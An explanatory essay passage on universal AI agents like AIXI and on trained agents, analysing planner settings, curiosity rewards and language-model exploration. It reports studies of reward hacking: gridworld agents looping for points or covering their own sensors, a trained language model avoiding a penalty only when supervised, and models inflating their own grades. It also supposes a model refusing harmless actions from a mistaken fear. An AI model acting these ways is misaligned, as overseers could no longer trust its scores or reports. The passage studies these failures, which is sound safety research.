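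Suppose the agent assigns a 97 percent chance that the next tile is safe and worth 0.9, and a 3 percent chance that it is a trap worth 0. Staying put is worth 0.3. AIξ values the move at 0.87, so it moves. The pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 also moves, because the safe model alone covers enough of its belief. With β = 0.99, the agent must include the trap model, which gives the move a worst-case value of 0, so the agent prefers to stay. But if it then draws the safe world and a mentor who would make the move, X exceeds Y by 0.6. The agent calls the mentor if this gap is larger than a random number between 0 and 2, which has a probability of 0.3. If the mentor steps onto the tile and survives, the trap model loses all its weight.

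Like Mentee, this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and its chance of asking for help goes to 0. It also has a safety guarantee that Mentee lacks. Let E be any event that has never happened, such as a particular catastrophe. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time by its own action is at most

(1 − β) / w(μ_E)

Here μ_E is a twin of the true environment that behaves identically until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever, and w(μ_E) is its prior weight. Like the twins in a dogmatic prior, μ_E keeps its weight relative to the true environment until E happens. While μ_E is among the models the agent consults, every plan that causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then chooses a plan with a higher worst-case value or, if there is none, calls the mentor.

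The designers need a model class rich enough to include the twin of the catastrophe E, but they don't have to describe E itself. Whether the class includes the twin depends on how much computation it takes to recognise E. The mentor can still cause E, so the designers have to trust the mentor not to.

The guarantee requires more extreme pessimism when the twin's weight is small. If w(μ_E) is one in a million, β must be at least 0.99999999 to keep the risk below 1 percent. Cohen and Hutter suggest first letting the mentor act alone for a long time. This removes weight from false models, so less extreme pessimism is enough afterwards.

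The agent can do better than its mentor. Suppose the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually chooses heads more than half the time.

In a forum post also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen lists his doubts about the design. A more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it acts for itself, and at a β that people could trust, it might never become much better than a human. Nobody can run it except with very simple model classes, and any workable approximation might lose the safety result. He mentions the idea of training an adversary to look for a simple model that fits the past but makes the agent's plan look bad.

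### A toy version with cliffs

Jamie Bernardi, David Reber and colleagues, advised by Cohen, built a small agent based on this design at AI Safety Camp, where new collaborators do short research projects. They describe it in *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp*.

Their agent is a variant of Q-learning and has no models of the world. It keeps a range of estimates for the long-term reward of each action, instead of a single number, and scores the action by a value from the lower half of that range. An action with uncertain results therefore scores lower than a familiar one with the same average.

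The team tested the agent in a gridworld where both movement and reward involved chance. Cliffs surrounded the grid, and stepping over the edge meant a reward of 0 forever. The agent eventually stopped asking for help, earned more reward than a mentor that moved safely but at random, and never fell off. The team's summary doesn't include the number of runs or the size of the grid.

Cohen and Hutter proved or hoped for these three properties, but the theorem about unprecedented events doesn't cover an agent without world models. Neither the agent nor its mentor ever went over the edge, so the agent couldn't have learned from experience that cliffs are bad. Its caution must have come from its initial estimates, much as Mentee's probably came from its prior.

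The grid is also small enough for a simpler method. Cohen and Hutter note that a weak agent in a simple world may stay safe by only taking actions it has seen the mentor take in the same state. That rule fails in a complex world, where the same state rarely recurs. Bernardi and colleagues planned to move on to balancing a pole on a cart, a task with a continuous range of states, so the agent would have to judge situations its mentor had never been in.

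## How far the planner and the model decide the results

AIXI has a planning part and a learning part, and Veness and colleagues note that a practical program has to approximate both. AIXIjs plans by sampling possible futures six steps ahead, and learns with one of two simplified models of the maze. AIμ lets us examine the planner separately. It knows the maze and the dispenser's position from the start, so all its mistakes are planning mistakes.

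### An agent with nothing to learn

In the standard maze, AIμ's mean reward stayed below the best possible average throughout the run. Aslanides attributes this to the planner, which wastes many of its samples on plans that go back and forth between the same tiles.

Part of the gap may come from the benchmark. For a dispenser D steps away, Aslanides gives the best possible average after t steps as

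(D/t) × (−1) + 100θ

This formula counts the dispenser's full average reward for the steps the agent spends walking there. If the dispenser is six steps away, the formula gives an average of about 75 over a run of 200 steps, but an agent that walks straight there and stays averages about 72.5. If Aslanides plotted the benchmark from this formula, even a perfect planner would fall short of it.

With very few samples per action, AIμ never found the dispenser, but its score approached the optimum as the number of samples increased. Aslanides considers 400 samples a realistic minimum for AIμ. AIξ needs more, because its simulated futures come from many possible mazes and vary more. The standard setting is 600, but he didn't run the same test on AIξ, so we don't know whether 600 is enough for it.

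Changing the planning horizon had little effect. Aslanides explains that a longer horizon needs exponentially more samples to be useful. There are 15,625 possible sequences of six actions and almost ten million of ten, so a horizon of ten would need 375,000 samples to cover the possibilities as well as a horizon of six. He adds that AIξ can often manage with a horizon of two, because it only has to detect unvisited tiles next to it.

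The maze may also have made the horizon seem unimportant. With a six-step horizon, AIμ would see no reward in any of its plans if the dispenser were much more than six steps away, and it would wander at random however many samples it had. Its score approached the optimum, so the dispenser is probably about six steps from the start or closer. That would also help explain why the MDL agent, which checks tiles from the top row down, found it early when θ was 1.

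### The chain environment

Aslanides tested the planner's search constant C in a simpler world, the chain environment, which is a row of states where the agent always knows its current state. One action returns the agent to the start and gives a reward of 4. The other moves it one state forward and gives no reward, except that the sixth forward move in a row gives 1,000 and completes the circuit. An agent that always moves forward earns an average of about 167 per step, compared with 4 for one that always goes back.

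C sets the size of the bonus the planner gives to actions it has rarely tried in its simulations. The table shows the bonus for an action the planner has tried in 100 of 200 samples, along with what AIμ did.

| C | Bonus | Behaviour of AIμ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.002 | Too short-sighted to collect the large reward |
| 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.01 to 0.12 | Optimal |
| 1, 5 and 10 | 0.23 to 2.3 | Found the large reward, but unreliably |

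These results make sense when the bonus is compared with the rewards. The planner divides total rewards by 6,000 here, so the large reward adds 0.167 to an action's score and six small rewards add 0.004. With a bonus below 0.004, the planner settles on the small rewards before it has found the large one, while a bonus above 0.167 keeps it spreading its samples widely even after it has found the large one. The settings that worked best give a bonus between these two values.

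The default is C = 1, which was unreliable on the chain. In the standard maze, a payout adds about 0.16 to an action's score, almost the same as the chain's large reward. AIξ usually has much less to guide it. A neighbouring tile with a 1 in 70 chance of being the dispenser adds about 0.01, while the bonus for an action tried in 120 of 600 samples is 0.23. The planner therefore samples AIξ's five actions almost equally until it finds a much better one. Aslanides doesn't report how C affects results in the maze, so the near-equal sampling may have lowered AIξ's scores in many of the experiments.

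Another reason for caution is theoretical. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2007) proved that UCT, the method that the AIXIjs planner extends, makes few mistakes in the long run but can take extremely long to get there. In their example, an agent can leave a path at any of D steps and collect a reward. The reward is slightly smaller at each successive exit, but the largest reward comes from completing the path.

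*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects an oversight in the proof. It finds that with 16 steps, UCT needs at least e^(e^25) samples to reach the best reward, a number with about 31 billion digits. Searching every possible plan would need only 65,536 samples.

The AIXIjs chain is much easier because it is shorter and its large reward is far bigger than its small ones. Even there, trying every plan would work better than sampling with a badly chosen C, since there are only 64 six-move plans. AIXIjs also includes value iteration, which calculates the best policy directly when the rules are known and the number of states is small. Comparing AIμ with that policy would show exactly how much reward the sampling planner loses.

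### Discounting experiments

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) used the same chain and rewards in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* to study how AIμ behaves under different kinds of discounting. They were interested in time inconsistency, which occurs when an agent departs from its earlier plan although it has learned nothing new. They counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from what the agent had planned one step earlier.

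They compared three kinds of discounting:

- Geometric discounting, with its fixed factor γ, never makes an ideal agent inconsistent.
- Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward d steps away the weight 1/(1 + sd), where s sets the steepness. The weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly, which can make an agent inconsistent.
- Power discounting gives a reward at time t the weight t^−β. It is consistent, but the agent's effective horizon grows as the agent gets older.

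Each run lasted 200 steps. The last column of the table is calculated from the printed rewards and formulas, not an experimental result.

| Discounting | What AIμ did | What an exact planner would do |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | Took the small reward up to γ = 0.4, was erratic at 0.5, and went for the large reward from 0.6 | Go for the large reward from about γ = 0.36 |
| Hyperbolic, s from 1 to 3 | Took the small reward below s = 1.8, procrastinated at 1.8, and went for the large reward above it | Go for the large reward at every value tested |
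| Power, β = 1.01 | Took the small reward for about 100 steps, then increasingly went for the large one | Go for the large reward from the first step |

At s = 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then set off for the large one. Because it kept remaking this plan instead of setting off, all 200 of its actions were inconsistent. Lamont and colleagues call this eternal procrastination.

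Hyperbolic discounting can have this effect, but it shouldn't with these numbers. Setting off immediately for the large reward is worth 100 to the agent, while taking one small reward first brings the total to only about 89. With the ten-step horizon Lamont and colleagues used, an exact planner would procrastinate only when s is above about 8. A larger s also means steeper discounting, which should make an agent more short-sighted, but their agent became more far-sighted as s increased. Either the code discounts differently from the printed formula or the paper misstates the settings. Lamont and colleagues name the exact version of the code they used, so someone could check.

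The change under power discounting has been attributed to the agent's growing effective horizon. But at the first step the agent already values the large reward at about 164 and seven small ones at about 10, so it shouldn't need a longer horizon to prefer the large reward.

The planner's bonus explains the result better. Power discounting shrinks the value of every future reward as the agent ages, but the bonus stays the same size. Early in the run, the small reward is worth much more than the bonus, so the planner rarely samples anything else. By step 100, the small reward's value has fallen by a factor of about 100, so the planner starts sampling other plans and finds the large reward. Lamont and colleagues noticed that the shrinking values disrupted planning, so they lowered C to 0.001 and used 100,000 samples to compensate.

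The erratic behaviour at γ = 0.5 probably also comes from the planner. Lamont and colleagues suggest that the two policies are nearly tied there, but collecting the large reward is worth about 32 to the agent and collecting the small one only 8.

No single value of C is best, also. With 10,000 samples and a horizon of ten, AIμ collected the large reward at C = 0.01, the same value that had made it too short-sighted in Aslanides's test. Lamont and colleagues conclude that the agent behaved as theory predicts if the planner has appropriate settings. This is a weak test of the theory if the settings are judged appropriate because they produce the expected behaviour.

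### Entropy seekers that earn more than AIξ

The Square and Shannon agents ignore reward, but with the location model they earned clearly more of it than AIξ. They stay on the dispenser once they find it, but AIξ has strong reason to do the same because it is trying to maximise reward.

Aslanides expected AIξ's reward to be an upper bound for any Bayesian agent with the same model and prior. He considered two explanations for the result and found neither convincing:

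- The planner may find it easier to locate unpredictability than reward. He doubted this because AIξ did no better when he gave it 2,000 samples per action instead of 600.
- The planner may have a bug that affects only agents that seek reward. He thought this unlikely because the agents' code differs by just one line, which defines their utility.

At the end of the thesis, he lists the result as an open problem and asks whether it comes from a bug or from something he doesn't understand. Aslanides and colleagues did not discuss it in 2017. The last change to Aslanides's code was in July 2020, and the repository's front page mentions no fix.

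One possible explanation is that the upper bound doesn't apply to a single maze. As Aslanides explains on the project's website, AIξ maximises the reward it expects under its mixture of environments. Here that is an average over every possible position of the dispenser. All 50 runs had the dispenser in the same place, so another agent could do better, as the MDL agent did when θ was 1. Testing the upper bound would require moving the dispenser between runs and having AIξ plan for the whole run, because the best plan for the next six steps may not be the best for 200.

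The planner could also put AIξ at a disadvantage even without a bug. If the simulated agent steps onto an unvisited tile that has a 1 in 70 chance of being the dispenser, AIξ gets a payout in only about one sample in 93, and the tile looks worthless in the rest. The Square agent gains a little even from a blank step, because it wasn't certain the step would be blank. About half of its expected gain comes from blank steps, so its estimates are less noisy. This supports the first of Aslanides's explanations. His test with 2,000 samples doesn't rule that explanation out, because that many samples would reduce the noise by less than half.

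Walls may matter even more, because the simulated walks consist largely of random moves, and in a corridor two of the five possible moves hit a wall. With the rewards in the thesis, AIξ gets 4 points less for a collision than for an ordinary step, which lowers its total by about 10 points over six random moves. That is more than the 6.5 points it could expect to gain from an unvisited neighbouring tile. AIξ may therefore undervalue narrow places, and the dispenser in this maze is in a corner. The entropy seekers lose no utility when they hit a wall they already know about. More samples wouldn't help AIξ much if most of the simulated moves were still random.

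Both ideas are conjectures, but they would be easy to test. Until the first reward, the agent can predict every percept except whether the dispenser will give a reward, and after a reward its best plan is to stay where it is. An exact six-step planner for the location model therefore needs to compare only 15,625 action sequences, which would take less computation than the sampling planner uses now.

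With exact planning and a dispenser that moved between runs, AIξ might still earn less than the entropy seekers, and the short horizon would then be the likely cause. If it earned more, an experimenter could restore the sampling planner to check whether it had caused the earlier shortfall. A separate run that penalized collisions no more than ordinary steps would test the idea about walls.

### Opposite results for the two models

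The reported rewards for AIξ also conflict. In his thesis, Aslanides reports that AIξ earns considerably less with the Dirichlet model than with the location model, but in the 2017 paper, he and his colleagues report that it earns significantly more.

The thesis and the paper both attribute their opposite results to the Dirichlet model giving the agent less information at the start. According to the thesis, this makes the maze harder to learn, while the paper claims that it encourages the agent to explore and keeps it from settling too early. Both effects are plausible, so we can't tell from these explanations which result to expect.

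Most of the stated settings are the same:

| | Thesis, 2016 | Paper, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 10 by 10, one dispenser, θ = 0.75 | Same description |
| Runs per agent | 50 | 50 |
| Samples, horizon and discount factor | 600, 6 and 0.99 | 600, 6 and 0.99 |
| Wall penalty | 5 | 10 |
| Length of runs | Usually 200 steps | Apparently longer |
| Exploration | More with the Dirichlet model | More with the Dirichlet model |
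| Mean reward | Higher with the location model | Higher with the Dirichlet model |
| Variation between runs | Higher with the location model | Higher with the Dirichlet model by the end |

The length of the runs could explain the whole difference, so both publications could be right. In an invented example, the agent with the location model finds the dispenser in a quarter of runs, after 40 steps, and stays there. With the Dirichlet model, the agent finds it in 45 percent of runs but keeps exploring and settles there only at step 150. After 200 steps, the location model has the higher mean, about 14 compared with 8, and its results vary more. After 1,000 steps, the Dirichlet model has the higher mean, about 28 compared with 17, and its results vary slightly more.

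The paper may also have used a larger or more difficult maze than the thesis. In the thesis, the Kullback-Leibler agent had visited an average of nearly 99 percent of the maze by step 200. In a run illustrated in the paper, the same kind of agent had visited just over 90 percent by step 440.

The higher wall penalty could matter too, if collisions in the simulated walks discourage AIξ from entering narrow places. Collisions would have more effect with the location model, where an unvisited tile has only a small chance of giving reward. With the Dirichlet model, an untried open tile has an even chance of giving reward, which easily outweighs a few collisions. More simply, someone may have swapped the labels in one of the reward plots, which would reverse both the means and the variation. Running both models in the same mazes for 1,000 steps, once with each wall penalty, would probably settle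 the question.

### Which results need a rerun

Results depend least on the planner when one option is much better than the others or when the agent hardly needs to plan. Examples include the Square and Shannon agents' fixation on the noise source, AIξ's paralysis under the 99 percent dogmatic prior, its detour to the blue tile, and the strict MDL agent's endless wait when θ is below 1.

Some comparisons probably have the right winner but an unreliable margin: the Kullback-Leibler agent's lead over the Square and Shannon agents with the Dirichlet model, and AIξ's lead over Thompson sampling. The same caution applies to the comparisons by Cohen and colleagues, which used the same planner settings.

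Comparisons that depend on how much reward AIξ earns need to be rerun. These include its results with the two models, its loss to the entropy seekers and the size of its loss to the MDL agent.

AIξ earns less reward with a dispenser that always pays than with θ = 0.75, almost certainly because of the approximation or the particular maze. An ideal agent could treat a random quarter of the certain payouts as if they hadn't happened, and would then do at least as well, averaged over all dispenser positions, as with θ = 0.75.

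The hyperbolic and power discounting experiments also need to be rerun with an exact planner, after the discount formulas in the code are checked. With the printed rewards, the agent should always go for the large one, so that reward would have to be much smaller for the experiments to show procrastination or a growing horizon.

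## Whether trained AI systems behave like the toy agents

Aslanides wrote his agents' beliefs, aims and planner by hand, whereas a neural network gets whatever beliefs and aims it has from training. A trained system may therefore fail in the same way as a toy agent but for a different reason, in which case a remedy that works on the toy agent may not work on the trained system.

### Deep reinforcement learning in small grids

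Several theorists of universal agents, including Leike, Everitt and Orseau, soon built test worlds for trained agents too. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, present eight safety problems in grids no larger than ten by ten. They argue that a small grid makes learning easy and limits the confounding factors when an agent fails. They also see the grids as a minimal safety check, because an algorithm that behaves unsafely in a simple grid is unlikely to behave safely in the real world, where testing is much harder. Passing proves little, since a test suite can't show that an algorithm has no safety problems.

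Each grid gives the agent a reward and has a hidden performance score that measures what the designers want. In some grids the two are identical, and the difficulty is something else, such as a change to the grid after training. An agent that seeks reward has a reason to overcome such difficulties, but not to correct a reward that differs from the hidden score.

Leike and colleagues trained two agents that combine reinforcement learning with neural networks, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each grid. They used 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. In the grids with a faulty reward, both agents generally learned to collect the reward while scoring badly on performance. In a boat race, the agent gets 3 points for entering an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, and both agents moved back and forth over one arrow instead of sailing round the track. In another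 grid, the agent should water tomatoes, but its reward counts the tomatoes that look watered. One tile puts a bucket over the agent's head, which makes every tomato look watered, and both agents used that tile.

The bucket is a delusion box, like the blue tile in AIXIjs. A2C and Rainbow first used it while moving at random, the reward rose, and training made the same move more likely. AIξ can tamper at the first opportunity because it predicts that tampering will raise its reward, while an agent without a model has to tamper by chance first.

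Other failures have no close counterpart in AIXIjs. When Leike and colleagues moved a bridge over a lava lake by one tile after training, Rainbow and A2C averaged −72.5 and −78.5 points per episode. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until the episode ended. AIξ keeps updating its beliefs throughout a run, so it doesn't depend on habits fixed during training. On an island surrounded by water, both agents learned to reach the goal, but only after falling into the water more than 100 times. They could keep learning because the grid restarted after every fall, whereas the traps in the universal agents' mazes are permanent.

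### Language models in the same grids

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned these grids into text and ran four language models in them without further training. The prompt showed the grid and the possible actions but didn't mention the goal, the rewards or safety.

In one grid, the shortest route to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. Crossing it lowers the reward by 30 points only if a supervisor is present, which happens in half the episodes, but it always lowers the hidden score by 30. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points of reward and a hidden score of 13.4. Çağatan and Zhao interpret such gaps as specification gaming, but they also report that all four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. Any model that does this will show a gap of about 15 points, even if it doesn't know the tile is forbidden, because its reward omits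 the penalty in half the episodes.

A model can also score well while misunderstanding its environment. In a grid that tests whether an agent accepts being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden score of 41.3. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile, marked "I", for an item to collect. When the tile switched it off, it concluded that it must have picked up the item.

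Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the reward from four of the grids. They used GRPO, a method in which a model makes several attempts from the same starting point and is trained to make the better attempts more likely. Before training, these models scored near the minimum and showed no comparable gap between reward and hidden score, so the later gaps came from the training.

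In the grid with the supervisor, the largest model reached a reward of about 40, roughly the maximum, and a hidden score of about 25. To earn that much reward, it must have avoided the penalty in most supervised episodes while still taking the shortcut in unsupervised ones, which is the best policy for the reward it received. In the boat race, the two largest models earned about 22 points but made almost no progress round the track.

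Çağatan and Zhao call these exploration failures. In their view, a language model is competent enough to find a nearby source of reward immediately, so it never tries the safer alternative. They tried prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer history, more precise credit for individual steps and a bonus for randomness, but the models still converged on the same behaviour.

Their diagnosis doesn't fit the boat race. An agent that moves back and forth gains 3 points and loses 2 every two steps, or 25 points in a 50-step episode. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which wasn't trained on the grid, completed laps and earned 24. A model that had tried both would have no reason to prefer the laps. More exploration wouldn't help in the supervised grid either, because the model never receives the hidden penalty. Like the Q-learning agents on Everitt and colleagues' corrupt tile, these models fail because training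 can't favour good behaviour if the reward doesn't distinguish it from bad.

The island grid is a clearer case of too little exploration. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, because drowning ends the episode and loses fewer points than wandering. Reaching the goal would have earned them 50 points, and one run of the largest model did learn to reach it. AIξ can also settle on a suboptimal policy, but it does so after estimating that further search would lose more reward than it gained. GRPO only compares the attempts the model happened to make, without estimating the value of further search.

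### Noisy televisions

When reward is rare, engineers often give an agent an extra reward for curiosity. In a common version, a neural network predicts the next observation, and the extra reward grows with the prediction error. This should draw the agent to places where the network hasn't yet learned to predict what comes next.

It also draws the agent to noise. If a television in the maze shows random pictures, the network cannot learn to predict them, so watching stays rewarding. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) credits this "noisy-TV problem" to work by Burda and colleagues in 2018, traces the underlying issue to Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991, and describes it as still open.

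The Shannon agent in AIXIjs, whose utility is −log ξ(e), fails next to its noise source for essentially the same reason. Suppose a network predicts the value x̂ for a pixel, and we read this as a normal distribution around x̂ with a fixed variance σ². If the pixel's actual value is x, then

−log p(x) = (x − x̂)² / 2σ² + constant

An agent rewarded for squared prediction error has the same utility as the Shannon agent, apart from a scale factor and an added constant. For a pixel that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 however long the network trains, whereas the error for a predictable pixel eventually falls to 0.

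*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports that an agent rewarded for raw prediction error failed completely in a grid with noisy cells. Random network distillation (RND) also failed completely when its input included the television's pixels. RND trains one network to imitate another with fixed random weights, and rewards the agent for observations on which the imitation is still poor. Each random picture is new, so the imitation stays poor.

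The distraction is weaker when the agent also has a task to do. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared an RND agent with one trained to reach a single goal, in a grid where one room contained a noisy television. The RND agent spent two to four times as long in that room, but the noise reduced its success rate by only about 11 percent, compared with 8 percent for the other agent. The RND agent also visited 91 percent of all possible states, compared with 36 percent for the other agent, because the television's random display multiplied the number of states. As with the tiles in AIXIjs, the count of states visited can be high even when the agent is learning little.

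The Kullback-Leibler agent ignores noise because it maximizes information gain, and engineers have tried to copy this by rewarding improvement in prediction instead of prediction error. Improvement is hard to measure from one observation. Suppose a network predicts 0.5 for a random pixel, observes a 1, and adjusts its prediction to 0.55. The squared error on that observation falls from 0.25 to about 0.20, even though the network has become slightly worse at predicting the pixel. An exact Bayesian agent that already knows the pixel is random would keep its prediction at 0.5 and measure no improvement.

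*Curiosity-Critic* found this problem in a method that Schmidhuber also proposed in 1991, which rewards the drop in error after each update. An agent using this method spent only 15 percent of its time in the predictable part of the grid early in training and 32 percent later. In these experiments it did worse than an agent that moved at random. The remedy from universal agents is sound in principle, but it helps a trained agent only if the agent estimates information gain well enough.

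*CIG* (2026) describes a harder set of tests, in which a designated action makes part of the display change at random. The agent controls when new noise appears but not what it looks like, and can produce any amount of it without moving. The task stays the same, so researchers can check whether an exploration method still finds the keys and crosses the rooms.

### Language models that stop exploring

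Researchers usually test exploration in language models with bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines, or "arms", whose average payouts it doesn't know. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested Google's Gemma2 models on these problems. When there were ten arms and the models didn't write out their reasoning before each choice, they tried only about a quarter of the arms and hardly any new ones after the first ten steps.

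The main cause was greediness, or choosing the best arm among the few tried so far. The study also found a frequency bias, in which a model repeats the most common action in its history, and a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model can work out a good strategy but doesn't follow it. AIξ has neither the frequency bias nor the gap. Its past choices of an arm affect its decisions only through what it learned from them, and it always takes the action its own calculation favours.

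Instructions also affect how foundation models explore, unlike AIξ, whose planner already accounts for the value of information. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) compared prompts that gave only a general aim with prompts that told the model to explore. With only the general aim, models often committed early to a worse arm.

Training on bandit problems can increase reward and still make this failure more common. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and counted how often they stopped choosing the best arm for the rest of a 300-round episode. The trained models lost less reward than the untrained model but abandoned the best arm more often.

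This result comes closest to AIξ's behaviour. In the example with 101 slot machines, AIξ never looks for the best one, yet over 100 steps it earns far more than Thompson sampling. A training method that rewards the total payout of short episodes likewise favours committing early. But the trained models also abandoned the best arm more often than theoretically optimal methods did, so part of their greediness was a mistake.

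The evidence from small mazes is less clear. *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026) tested each language model on ten mazes of each type, with ten attempts per maze. Most models beat a random walk in the smallest mazes, but none did in mazes of 5 by 4 tiles or larger. The models included GPT-4o Mini and a lightweight version of Gemini 3.1, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. A model that tries to explore could also fail because it loses track of where it is.

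*LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026) uses a design that could separate these causes. The model sees only a 5-by-5 window of a 19-by-21 grid. In one task it must reveal the whole grid, and in the other it must reach a goal by a short path. Some grids have shallow, dead-end side bays that look promising. Both tasks use the same window and rules, so if a model does well in one and badly in the other, the difference isn't due to what it can see.

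### Labels that act like a bad prior

A dogmatic prior stops AIXI from testing a false belief. A language model has no explicit prior, but its training on text gives it expectations about what words mean, and these can have a similar effect.

*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested three models on a bandit with three arms that paid 75, 50 and 25 points. In the simplest version, each arm always paid the same amount, so one try was enough to learn its value. Only the names of the arms changed. They could be random strings or informative words such as "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". In the misleading version, the arm called "Highest" paid 25 and the one called "Lowest" paid 75.

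The table gives the share of the possible loss that each model incurred when the arms had rank names. A score of 0 means the model always chose the best arm, and 1 means it always chose the worst. UCB1, a standard bandit method that ignores names, scored 0.15. Each range covers three settings: an explicit bandit problem, a choice of farmland and a clothing recommendation.

| Model | Random names | Helpful rank names | Misleading rank names |
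|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 to 0.16 | 0.00 to 0.03 | 0.71 to 0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.29 to 0.47 | 0.00 to 0.04 | 0.79 to 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 to 0.15 | 0.17 to 0.27 |

In the clothing task, OLMo chose the worst arm at every step because that arm was named "Highest". Gemini largely ignored the rank names, but its score there rose to 0.56 when the names drew on real-world knowledge. Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

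The models' behaviour is self-confirming, like the dogmatic agent's. If "Highest" pays 25 and the model predicts that "Lowest" pays even less, it has no reason to try "Lowest". The payouts of 25 never contradict that prediction, although trying "Lowest" once would.

The theorem's escape condition, which lets the agent deviate if its current policy brings almost no reward, also has a parallel in the models. When Austin and colleagues subtracted 100 points from every payout, making all of them negative without changing which arm was best, the models explored much more. In a separate test, the chance that Qwen3 or OLMo would switch arms after a single payout rose sharply once that payout fell below zero.

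The mechanisms differ, however. The dogmatic agent keeps to its policy because it expects deviating to bring permanent disaster, while these models could return to the first arm at the next step and lose almost nothing. With many steps left, an ideal planner would try all three arms unless its prior made it nearly certain of their order. The models also seem to treat zero as the line between good and bad results, probably because rewards in their training text usually follow that convention. AIξ, by contrast, would abandon its policy only if it expected an alternative to be better. The models explored much more when a prompt warned them about misleading names and told them to explore, whereas a dogmatic prior can persist through any amount of experience gained by following the prescribed policy.

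Misleading names are the closest counterpart to a dogmatic prior for trained systems in these studies, but they are a mild one. A closer match would be a model that refuses a harmless action because it wrongly expects irreversible harm, and keeps this belief because it never tries the action.

### Models that grade themselves

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting gave language models direct control over their reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. There were three conditions:

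- Control: an outside measure of quality sets the reward.
- Honest: the model also grades its own answer, but the grade doesn't affect the reward.
- Selfgrade: the model's own grade is the reward.

On summaries, Llama's reward in the selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while the outside measure of quality stayed at about 0.05. With outside rewards, both were about 0.20. The average grade exceeded actual quality by 0.92 in the selfgrade condition. The gap was 0.55 in the honest condition, where the model had no incentive to overrate itself, so more than half of the inflation occurred without one. On film reviews, the inflation in the selfgrade condition was only about 0.20.

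Africa and Ting also prove a simple theorem. Suppose a tampering action always yields the maximum reward of 1, and honest work yields at most r on average. Then tampering is worth at least 1 − r more than a step of honest work, whatever the discount factor. This resembles Ring and Orseau's argument about the delusion box, for an agent that is certain it has one.

The theorem describes the best policy, but the experiment doesn't show that any model tampered because it had worked out what that policy was. The models were trained with REINFORCE, which makes an output more likely if it earned more reward than usual. An output that contains a high grade always earns more than usual, so training raises the grades even if nothing in the model represents them as its reward. The models could also tamper without giving up the task. They could write a good summary and then give it a grade of 1. Mistral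 did something similar in arithmetic, inflating its grades while still getting 75 percent of the answers right.

AIξ abandons its search for the dispenser because it predicts a larger reward from the blue tile. The self-grading models reached a similar result through repetition during training. To show that they also choose actions by predicting reward, an experimenter would have to tell a trained model that low grades now earn the reward and find that its grades fall before any new training.

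### Turner's objection

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that we shouldn't expect trained agents to seek reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses to get reward without doing the task over doing the task for no reward. AIXI is one by definition. He accepts that AIXI would kill its operators and wirehead under almost any reward function, but considers this irrelevant in practice because he knows of no kind of reinforcement learning that tends towards AIXI as it improves.

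His argument starts from what reward does in training. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to that action, and those are probably about rubbish and bins. If the robot later learns about the button, it may understand that pressing it would change its habits, but training hasn't taught it to want that. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would turn it into a robot that no longer clears rubbish.

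Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that pursue reward, because training selects equally for everything that goes along with it. If the agent gets reward only for reaching a red object, training favours agents that seek red objects just as much as agents that seek reward. Similarly, evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but few people make that their main aim.

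Turner also points out that theorems guaranteeing the best possible reward assume the agent tries everything, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues proved much the same about asymptotically optimal agents. If a trained agent never tries the reward button, training can't reinforce pressing it, so Turner recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent can understand the consequences. Africa and Ting's models had the button from the first round, so their inflated grades are what Turner would expect, and the grades don't show that a model values reward for its own sake.

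Other replies limit the argument's scope. According to the forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer gwern argued that many reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. This is clearest for programs that plan with an explicit model, such as the AIXIjs agents, because they compare actions by predicted reward. Turner later added a note that his essay concerns methods without such a model, including REINFORCE and PPO.

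Some critics also distinguish what the training algorithm optimizes for from what the trained system pursues. The algorithm may push towards more reward even if the resulting system has no goal that involves reward. This distinction resolves much of the disagreement over wording, but it leaves open what the trained system pursues.

The most important reply for language models is that they have already read about rewards, graders and tests before reinforcement learning begins. The robot in the example had no thoughts about reward that the button could strengthen. A language model may think about its grader from the start, and training can strengthen those thoughts when they lead to better scores. Turner wrote in the original essay that he hadn't analysed this case. He also noted that training on many different tasks might favour thoughts about reward, because they are useful in every task,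 whereas task-specific habits are not.

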